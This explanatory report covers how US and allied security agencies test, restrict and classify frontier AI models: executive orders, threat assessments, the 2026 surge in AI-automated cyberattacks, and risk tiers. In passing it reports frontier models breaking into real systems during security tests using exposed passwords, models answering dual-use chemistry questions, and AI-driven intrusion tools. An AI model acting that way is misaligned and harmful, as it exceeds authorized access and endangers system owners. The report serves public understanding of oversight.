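# How national security agencies regulate advanced AI through risk tiers, classified evaluation and dual-use controls

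## Which agencies are involved, and what powers do they have over AI?

National security agencies are the defence ministries, the intelligence services, and the nuclear, cyber and export-control bodies that serve the same ends. They have used artificial intelligence (AI) for many years, mostly in narrow tools such as those that sort surveillance images. In the early 2020s private companies began to sell general-purpose models, which write text and software and answer questions in almost any field, and the best of these became useful to soldiers, spies and criminals. The agencies now buy such models, test them and sometimes decide who may have them. In the United States they do this largely under powers that Congress had already given them to guard secret networks, buy equipment and license exports, rather than under a law written for AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts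 the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the current administration's approach similarly, as governance through cybersecurity, procurement and infrastructure policy instead of a regulatory regime.

### The agencies

The United States has each main kind of national security agency. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the defence ministry. It runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, is the signals intelligence agency. It intercepts foreign communications, makes and breaks codes, and protects the government's classified networks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) serves as the domestic security service, looking for spies and terrorists alongside its ordinary police work. In Britain, MI5 handles domestic security separately from the police.

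The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Its scientists can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct, which few people elsewhere can do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the computers of civilian departments and helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, administers export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad.

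The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates the intelligence services and has also led a presidential task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI in general, though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists both security officials and others among the task force's members, including the Department of Defense's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator.

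Civilian offices do part of the testing, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI has a civilian home and budget, but its work is less clearly civilian, because experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

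ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put that budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, receives. The institute is part of the British government's science and technology department and also tests advanced models. The same article reported that the US office had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that the White House had recently asked the US office's staff to report to it informally.

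### What the agencies are dealing with

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time, so the list changes from month to month. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge. A developer that keeps the weights private sells access over the internet and can cut off customers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and no one can recall the copies.

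A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Companies use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but the agencies worry about foreign competitors who use it without permission.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, but they do not remove the model's ability to fulfil them. NIST explains that developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them.

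Governments put dual-use technology under export control because it has both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens the most capable AI models to the sensors, lasers and avionics on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments about which such goods to control. People who test AI use "dual-use" more loosely, for knowledge that can do good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, worked with CAISI on a test of 600 such questions in chemistry. Some concern protein synthesis, where the same procedure can yield a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use.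 Officials can compare a laser's specification with a control list, but the comparison is much harder for a model because its harmful and harmless uses come from the same weights.

### User, tester and gatekeeper

An agency can be a user that runs an AI model for its own work, a tester that measures what the model can do, or a gatekeeper that decides who else may have it. The Department of Defense is mainly a user, CAISI a tester, and the Bureau of Industry and Security a gatekeeper. The NSA is to some degree all three. It uses AI in its own operations. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, it also helps run a secret test of models' cyber abilities, and its director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models", which the government asks to see before release.

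Testing tends to go to the agency that holds the relevant secrets. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, President Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI divided the work among three agencies. The civilian institute was to run voluntary, unclassified tests, the NSA was to run classified tests of how models could aid cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy was to cover nuclear and radiological risks. President Donald Trump has since replaced that memorandum, but his own order keeps the NSA in the lead on classified cyber testing.

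The roles conflict because the people in them want different things. A user wants the most capable model soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the security agencies to make frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". A gatekeeper may want the same model held back, since whatever helps an American analyst find a software flaw will also help a foreign hacker. A tester needs time and the developer's trust. A company will presumably be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if the findings can lead to a ban.

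Within a few months of 2026, the government pushed for fewer limits on Anthropic's AI models as a customer and restricted access to them as a gatekeeper. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in February the company insisted that the Department of Defense not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the department could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude. Anthropic then disclosed that another model, Claude Mythos, was highly proficient at finding flaws in computer code, and for a time both the company and the administration tried to restrict access to it. By July, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend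 access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Such conflicts are harder to settle because the agencies depend on a few suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own and cannot replicate. An order that harms a developer can therefore also harm the agencies that rely on its models.

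### The legal instruments

How hard an agency can press a company depends on the instrument it uses.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, companies included | The legislature, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, on the security of government computers |
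| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president or a successor | Executive Order 14409, on the security of frontier models |
| Presidential memorandum | Federal agencies | The president or a successor | NSPM-11, on the agencies' own use of AI |
| Export licence | The exporter, on pain of fines or prosecution | The bureau that issued it | Permission to ship advanced AI chips abroad |
| Procurement contract | The government and its supplier | The parties, on the contract's terms | A defence contract for access to a model |
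| Voluntary agreement | Companies that choose to take part | Any company that stops taking part | CAISI's testing agreements |

An executive order gives the president limited power over private companies because it only tells agencies how to use the powers they already have. A president who wants to impose a new duty on companies usually needs a statute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409, expressly states that its frontier-model section does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. Executive orders are also easy to reverse, and Biden's main order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. A presidential memorandum has much the same force, but the government need not publish it and can keep parts of it secret. For example, Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11.

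Export licences and contracts apply directly to companies. In a contract, the government can ask for commitments that no statute requires, such as an assurance that the supplier will not disable or materially alter a model without official approval. This, along with the power to end the contract, gives the government considerable influence over firms that want its business but very little over other firms.

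Companies face no legal penalty for staying out of a voluntary agreement, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join. In practice, companies may face considerable pressure to join, because the government that invites them to submit models for testing is also a large customer and controls their export licences.

### National security systems and NSPM-12

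The NSA's firmest legal powers concern national security systems, which are government computer systems that are classified or serve military or intelligence missions. The statutory definition, which the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises, covers systems used for intelligence work, secret codes, command of military forces and weapons, including systems that others operate on the government's behalf.

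Officials classify information by the harm its disclosure would do. They label it Confidential if they expect damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Some material is also labelled Sensitive Compartmented Information, usually because it would reveal intelligence sources or methods. Even an official with a Top Secret clearance needs admission to the particular compartment to read it. Special access programmes restrict other secrets in a similar way. These levels matter for AI because a model cleared for a Secret network may still lack approval for a Top Secret one, and a tester can share results only with people who hold the right clearance.

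On 12 June 2026, Trump restated in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) that the NSA's director is the "National Manager" for national security systems. If the director knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat to these systems, or has intelligence that an adversary intends to target them, he may issue an emergency directive requiring the head of an agency to take any lawful action to protect the system concerned. This power also covers systems that contractors run for agencies. The director also sets minimum standards for cryptography and operates a technical centre that evaluates and certifies the systems' security.

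The Committee on National Security Systems sets the standing rules, and agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with its directives. Its four seats belong to the NSA, the Department of Defense, the director of national intelligence and the White House budget office, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The NSA director, as National Manager, previously issued binding operational directives alone. Under NSPM-12, the committee incorporates the ones it wants to keep into its own directives, and the NSA director rescinds the originals. The NSA director can still act alone in an emergency but now shares control of the everyday rules.

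NSPM-12 mentions AI only in passing and affects it indirectly. When an agency runs a model on a classified network, the model becomes part of a national security system. In an emergency, the director could then order the agency to disconnect it. The memorandum gives the director no comparable power over a model that a company offers to the public.

### From 2023 to December 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023 and issued a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and in July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan that presented AI as a race, primarily with China. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense reached a crisis point in February 2026. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump signed Executive Order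 14409 on 2 June, NSPM-11 on 5 June and NSPM-12 a week later. In August the White House finalised the voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September. The vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump named Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies agreed to hire external safety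 auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

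## Which AI risks do defence and intelligence agencies put first?

The cyber agencies put AI-assisted hacking first, and during 2026 it became the subject of most public warnings from the US and its closest allies. The wider US intelligence community, which has to weigh AI against threats ranging from drug cartels to nuclear missiles, was more worried in March 2026 about the US losing its technological lead to China than about AI-assisted hacking. Published assessments contain much less about AI that helps someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, or AI that escapes human control.

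### The American threat assessment

US law requires the intelligence agencies to report on worldwide threats every year. The latest Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) draws on information available up to 14 March and mainly covers the following year. The top concerns it lists for the American homeland are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition with major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI appears in a later chapter on technology, alongside quantum computing, and is not among those top concerns.

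The analysts' main concern in that chapter is that other countries' progress in AI threatens American economic and military advantages. They call China the most capable competitor and judge that it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. They also note that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars, and that it could help design weapons and make drones more autonomous. They mention its use in cyber operations only briefly. The separate pages on hacking describe China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, but do not mention AI.

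The assessment's AI pages list things that AI has the potential to do, with no grading of likelihood, so a reader cannot tell how likely the analysts think any particular harm is within the year. Elsewhere in the assessment, the analysts grade their judgements with words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", as when they write that adversary states "probably" maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes.

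Priorities have also changed from year to year, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) shows by comparing three editions. In 2024 the analysts raised the possibility of new chemical weapons and warned that authoritarian governments could use AI for fake content and surveillance. In 2025 they focused more on Russia's battlefield use of AI and China's national strategy. The 2026 edition gives AI far more prominence but does not meaningfully discuss disinformation or election interference. The danger had not obviously shrunk, since the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, warned about it that same week. A likelier explanation for the omission seems to be that, as Defense One notes, the Republican party and the Trump administration had spent the previous two years dismantling programmes against misinformation.

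### Britain's forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, makes forecasts that are narrower than those in the American assessment and easier to check. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, covers only the use of AI to break into computers. According to Tech Monitor, Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment.

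The NCSC takes its terms for likelihood from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. Its main judgements for the period to 2027 were as follows.

| Judgement | Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| More states, criminals and other groups will gain AI-enabled tools for intrusion | Highly likely | 80–90% |
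| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay as they are | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 5% or less |

The NCSC expected the most significant change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. When a developer learns of a flaw, it issues a patch to fix it, which every organisation using the software must install. Attackers can exploit a flaw before the developer finds it, or target organisations that have not yet installed the patch. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but the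 NCSC expected many to fall behind.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) extended its outlook to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and in its annual review. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the centre judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The centre also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had earlier warned that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

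### Why cyberattack moved to the front in 2026

In April 2026, weeks after the American assessment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a code-analysing model that both the company and the Trump administration then tried to restrict. Executive Order 14409 followed in June, and its secret threshold concerns only a model's cyber abilities.

The announcement presumably mattered so much because it gave officials an actual capability to examine rather than a forecast. Until then, agencies had mostly asked what a hostile state might build, but now an American company already had the capability, and its decisions about customers and release dates would affect who else got it.

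On 22 June the heads of six cyber agencies published a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The Five Eyes are close intelligence-sharing partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The agency heads expected frontier models to exceed what industry was anticipating and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked company leaders to disconnect systems that need not be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit access and rehearse for a breach. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call two days later.

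The officials gave no probabilities with their warning and no evidence for it. They did not name a model, so the link to Mythos Preview is inferred from the timing. They were also vague about what would happen within months, which makes it hard to judge whether the forecast was accurate.

The evidence was mixed for most of the summer. Software makers issued patches at record rates, which suggested that AI was finding many more flaws, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, Martin (2026) reported in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. This was still true when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November. By then, Horne noted, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

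Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software, originally built for authorised security testing, that lets an AI model carry out many steps of an intrusion by itself. It works faster and searches more thoroughly than a person, and it costs little to run. However, the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capabilities. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier.

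On 5 December, the FBI warned of the same trend in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describing a shift towards "largely automated" attacks in which AI assists with everything from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. Attackers had run such campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The FBI did not identify victims or culprits (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

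These reports support the decision to put cyber risk first, but they do not show that restricted frontier models caused the attacks. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to freely available attack software, used with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Holding back a model like Mythos Preview does not affect the open-weight models that attackers already have, but it may delay a more serious danger. On 1 December the NCSC published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

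### The other risks

**Rivals' military AI** gets the most space after cyberattack. Better AI could let an opposing army find targets sooner, decide faster and operate more drones with fewer people. The American analysts treat this as part of a contest for technological leadership that also covers advanced chips, and China's security officials describe the contest in similar terms. In an April 2026 editorial, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six categories of threat to China, including the great-power technology contest, espionage, terrorism and foreign-backed subversion, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that he saw military AI as an emerging front in that contest. Each government can therefore cite the other's programme as a reason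 to speed up its own.

**Theft and distillation** were the subject of an advisory by the FBI, the NSA and CISA in September 2026. A rival that steals a model's weights or distils it saves research costs and need not keep the original developer's safeguards. The agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling leading American models since at least late 2024 (Associated Press, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. The American commentator Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before a congressional committee in April, argued that such methods naturally escalate towards substantial support from China's security services.

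In June, China's security ministry warned citizens that their data could leak or cross the border without authorisation if they used relay services, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). These services are intermediaries that give people in China access to American models whose makers do not support users there.

**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons** get surprisingly little attention as an AI risk. A capable model could gather scattered specialist knowledge, explain it to someone without training and help correct their mistakes. That could matter most for biological weapons, with which a small group might do enormous harm. The 2026 US assessment spends several pages on these weapons, but it says novel biological threats could come from advances in biotechnology, including synthetic biology and gene editing, and does not mention AI there. Officials may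 still take the danger seriously. The Department of Energy has had a role in testing models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024, and the assessment's one-year horizon favours threats that are already visible. Some of the analysis is probably also too sensitive to publish.

The U.S. Intelligence Community addresses **AI that escapes control** in two sentences, writing that humans must keep control of the machines and how people use them, and that developers must reduce the risks of autonomy before deploying AI widely. The harm would come from a system that takes actions its operators did not authorise and cannot easily stop. Minor examples occurred in the summer of 2026. Martin reported that models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems during security tests, usually by simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

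**Dependence on a vendor** that can withdraw or alter its product has come up mainly in the US government's disputes with its own suppliers. The American assessment's AI chapter does not discuss it.

### How analysts reach a judgement

Intelligence analysts traditionally separate what a rival can do from what it wants to do. In the American assessment, for example, analysts judge that China's armed forces are making steady but uneven progress on the capabilities they would need to seize Taiwan. They judge separately that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. A reader who saw only the first judgement would be much more alarmed than one who saw both.

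AI mostly changes the capability half of this analysis. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Capability used to be fairly stable, because a state needed years to train hackers or build missiles. Now a criminal group can gain a new capability the week a developer releases a model. Intent is also harder to assess when the possible users include thousands of unknown people as well as four or five governments.

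The NCSC judges capability by combining classified intelligence with information from industry, academic work and public sources. Its analysts express their uncertainty with the yardstick and state any assumptions behind a judgement. For instance, the warning about critical systems holds only if defences lag or stay as they are. The centre also cautioned in 2025 that technical surprise was likely, which implies that its own forecasts could be wrong.

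Officials who use an assessment have to consider harm as well as probability. Suppose an attack has a 30 per cent chance of happening, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick, and would cost £100 million. A precaution certain to prevent it is worth up to £30 million. This is why security agencies spend so much effort on events they do not expect. The reasoning fails if officials imagine a catastrophe without estimating its probability, because a large enough harm can then seem to justify any measure.

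### Secret sources and the incentive to warn

Outsiders can rarely check the agencies' evidence. The FBI has good reasons not to name the victims of an attack, and an intelligence service that revealed how it knew a rival's plans would soon lose its source. But secrecy also shields weak judgements from scrutiny. When the American agencies say that Beijing was "likely" aware of distillation, a reader cannot tell whether they intercepted messages or inferred it from how Chinese companies usually work.

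Agencies also have reasons to exaggerate. An official who misses a major attack will probably face an inquiry, whereas one who warns of an attack that never comes usually faces much milder consequences. Warnings can also help agencies secure funding. The review in which the NCSC predicted more attacks also described a new £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC has an interest in this spending, though it may be entirely justified.

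Caution in a threat assessment can be as much of a problem as alarm. The National Interest (2026), a foreign-policy magazine, largely praised the American assessment's cyber analysis but complained that it hedged on specific operations that adversaries were already conducting. The assessment also left AI out of its pages on hacking only weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an omission that an incentive to warn does not explain.

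The British forecast of May 2025 has held up fairly well so far. The NCSC expected AI to strengthen familiar techniques instead of creating new ones, and its findings in November 2026 fit that. The forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 is harder to judge. The FBI now describes attacks as "largely automated", which is close, but the NCSC does not consider the tools behind the autumn attacks advanced. Even a clear case of such an attack would not prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. The Five Eyes officials were right that attacks would increase within months, but the reported attacks do not yet show the fundamental transformation they predicted.

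The best argument for early warnings is that precautions take time. A hospital cannot replace its old systems in the week after criminals start to exploit them. Attacks began to rise only about three months after the Five Eyes statement, so an organisation that had waited for proof would have had little time to prepare. The advice was worth following even if the forecast had been wrong, because faster patching and tighter access controls also protect against ordinary hackers.

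This defence is weaker for measures with serious drawbacks, such as keeping a model off the market. Martin reported that British officials used frontier AI to search live government systems in a pilot called Project DROMOS and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. A restriction that keeps such a model from attackers can also keep it from the hospitals, banks and small software developers that need to find their own flaws before attackers do. The agencies should therefore need stronger evidence to restrict a model than to tell companies to install patches.

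## How do they sort AI systems into risk tiers?

Officials use risk tiers to decide which AI faces stricter rules. Each tier is a category of systems or uses with its own duties or bans. Since 2023 the US government has sorted AI in three ways: by what an agency uses it for, by how much computing power went into training it, and by how well it performs on a test. A system can be in the strictest tier under one method and not be covered by the others at all.

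### The 2024 framework for security agencies

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, a companion to Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI (National Security Memorandum 25), set out the most detailed risk tiers that the US government has published for its security agencies. It covered AI that formed part of a national security system. The tiers applied to uses rather than models, so an agency could run the same model under no special rules to translate newspapers and under strict ones to identify suspected terrorists.

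The framework banned nine uses. It allowed a larger group, called "high-impact", only with safeguards. AI that shaped decisions about an agency's own staff, such as hiring and promotion, required the same safeguards and some extra ones, including telling people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Other uses had no compulsory safeguards. Several subjects appeared among both the banned and the high-impact uses, and whether a use was banned or high-impact often depended on how much the agency delegated to the AI.

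| Subject | Banned | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people | Profiling, targeting or tracking them solely because they exercise their legal rights | Identifying or tracking them in real time solely from biometrics, such as faces, for military or police action |
| Immigration cases | Making the final decision | Significantly influencing the decision |
| Intelligence analysis | Issuing a report based solely on AI without a sufficient warning | Using AI as the only means of producing a finished report |
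| Weapons of mass destruction | Removing the human from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Designing or testing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally become usable as weapons |

The remaining bans covered unlawful limits on free speech or access to legal advice, unlawful discrimination, most attempts to read people's emotions, and guessing traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometrics alone. Agencies also could not use AI to estimate casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

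These bans were narrower than they look. Some forbade only conduct that was already unlawful, and the ban on casualty estimates allowed an agency to proceed if it tested and supervised its system. The word "solely" also limited what was banned. An agency could not track people solely because they had attended a protest, but the ban might not have applied if the agency had also considered their travel or contacts.

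AI counted as high-impact if its output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to such things as national security, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Because that test is vague, the framework also listed activities that agencies had to presume were high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. Besides those in the table, the list included labelling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat in a way that could affect their liberty or job, and deploying certain malicious software that rewrites its own code or spreads without human oversight. A separate Department of Defense directive covered autonomous weapons.

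### Safeguards and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency first had to write down the system's purpose, its expected benefit and how it might fail. The agency also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system.

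The agency then had to check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. The agency had to train operators in the system's limits, make a named person accountable for decisions, and give staff a way to report misuse. It also had to look for discriminatory errors and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Once the system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it and list it in an annual inventory for the president's national security adviser.

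An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground was broad enough to justify waiving many rules that an agency found inconvenient. But the officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. Their civil liberties and privacy officers also had to explain each waiver's scope and reasons in annual reports, which were public as far as the protection of secrets allowed. The officer could not grant waivers for the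 banned uses.

Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance on 5 June 2026, when he signed NSPM-11. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described the old memorandum as outdated and criticized its "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objected that agencies must still respect civil liberties but now have little guidance on how to do so. The objection seems fair on risk tiers. For example, NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but officials cannot tell from it which surveillance tools need an assessment before use.

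### The civilian category and the missing replacement

Civilian departments still have a high-impact category, which comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21. It replaced a 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and merged that memorandum's separate categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

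That definition and many of the safeguards, including testing and an impact assessment before deployment, closely resemble those in the 2024 framework. An agency that cannot meet the safeguards must stop using the AI for that purpose. M-25-21 requires more openness about exceptions, because agencies must generally publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it. But it has no list of banned uses, and it exempts small, short pilot projects if the chief AI officer approves them.

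Its main limitation for security agencies is its scope. Vought excluded AI that forms part of a national security system. He also exempted the intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules, even for ordinary office systems, though he encouraged them to follow the practices. The Department of Defense must apply the rules to its ordinary systems but need not publish an inventory of them.

The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies a lot of discretion. M-25-21 presumes that tools that screen job applicants are high-impact. In August 2026, the director of the federal personnel office advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that these tools typically are not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and justifies the decision from it. If officials merely approve what the AI recommends, the agency must treat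 the tool as high-impact.

Kupor's distinction is sensible for a single job application but harder to apply to a long list of candidates. Suppose an AI model ranks 10,000 people and an official carefully reviews the top 50. The official exercises independent judgement about those 50, but the model's ranking alone rules out the other 9,950. Agencies also classify their own tools and have a reason to choose the lighter category. Kupor opened the same memorandum by warning agencies that failing to adopt AI might be harming federal hiring.

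In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. They were to keep it as consistent with M-25-21 as was appropriate, which suggests some kind of high-impact category. No version appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether tiers now govern AI on classified networks. The committee and the director may have missed the deadline, or they may have issued the policy without publishing it.

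### Computing power

Tiers based on use govern an agency's own conduct, but they do little about powerful models that others control. The Biden administration sorted those models by the amount of computing used to train them. A developer can calculate this amount before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do or who will use it.

The usual unit of computation is the operation, a single arithmetical step such as a multiplication. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the model had done in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a dangerous organism. Owners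 of computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days.

These thresholds no longer apply, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Treasury's rules on outbound investment, which took effect that same month, still use computing thresholds. They restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain technologies.

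| Rule | General threshold, in operations | Threshold for mainly biological data | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 10²³ | The developer reports to the government |
| Outbound investment, upper tier | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | American investors may not take part |
| Outbound investment, lower tier | 10²³ | None of its own | American investors must notify the Treasury |

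The general thresholds for investment are lower, presumably because they are meant to keep American money and expertise from companies that are still catching up. Congress wrote the investment programme into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to issue new regulations, so the figures may change. The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold for general-purpose models, alongside categories based on use.

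A common rule of thumb gives a good estimate of where a model stands:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It performs about four more per parameter to work out how the parameter should change, for a total of about six.

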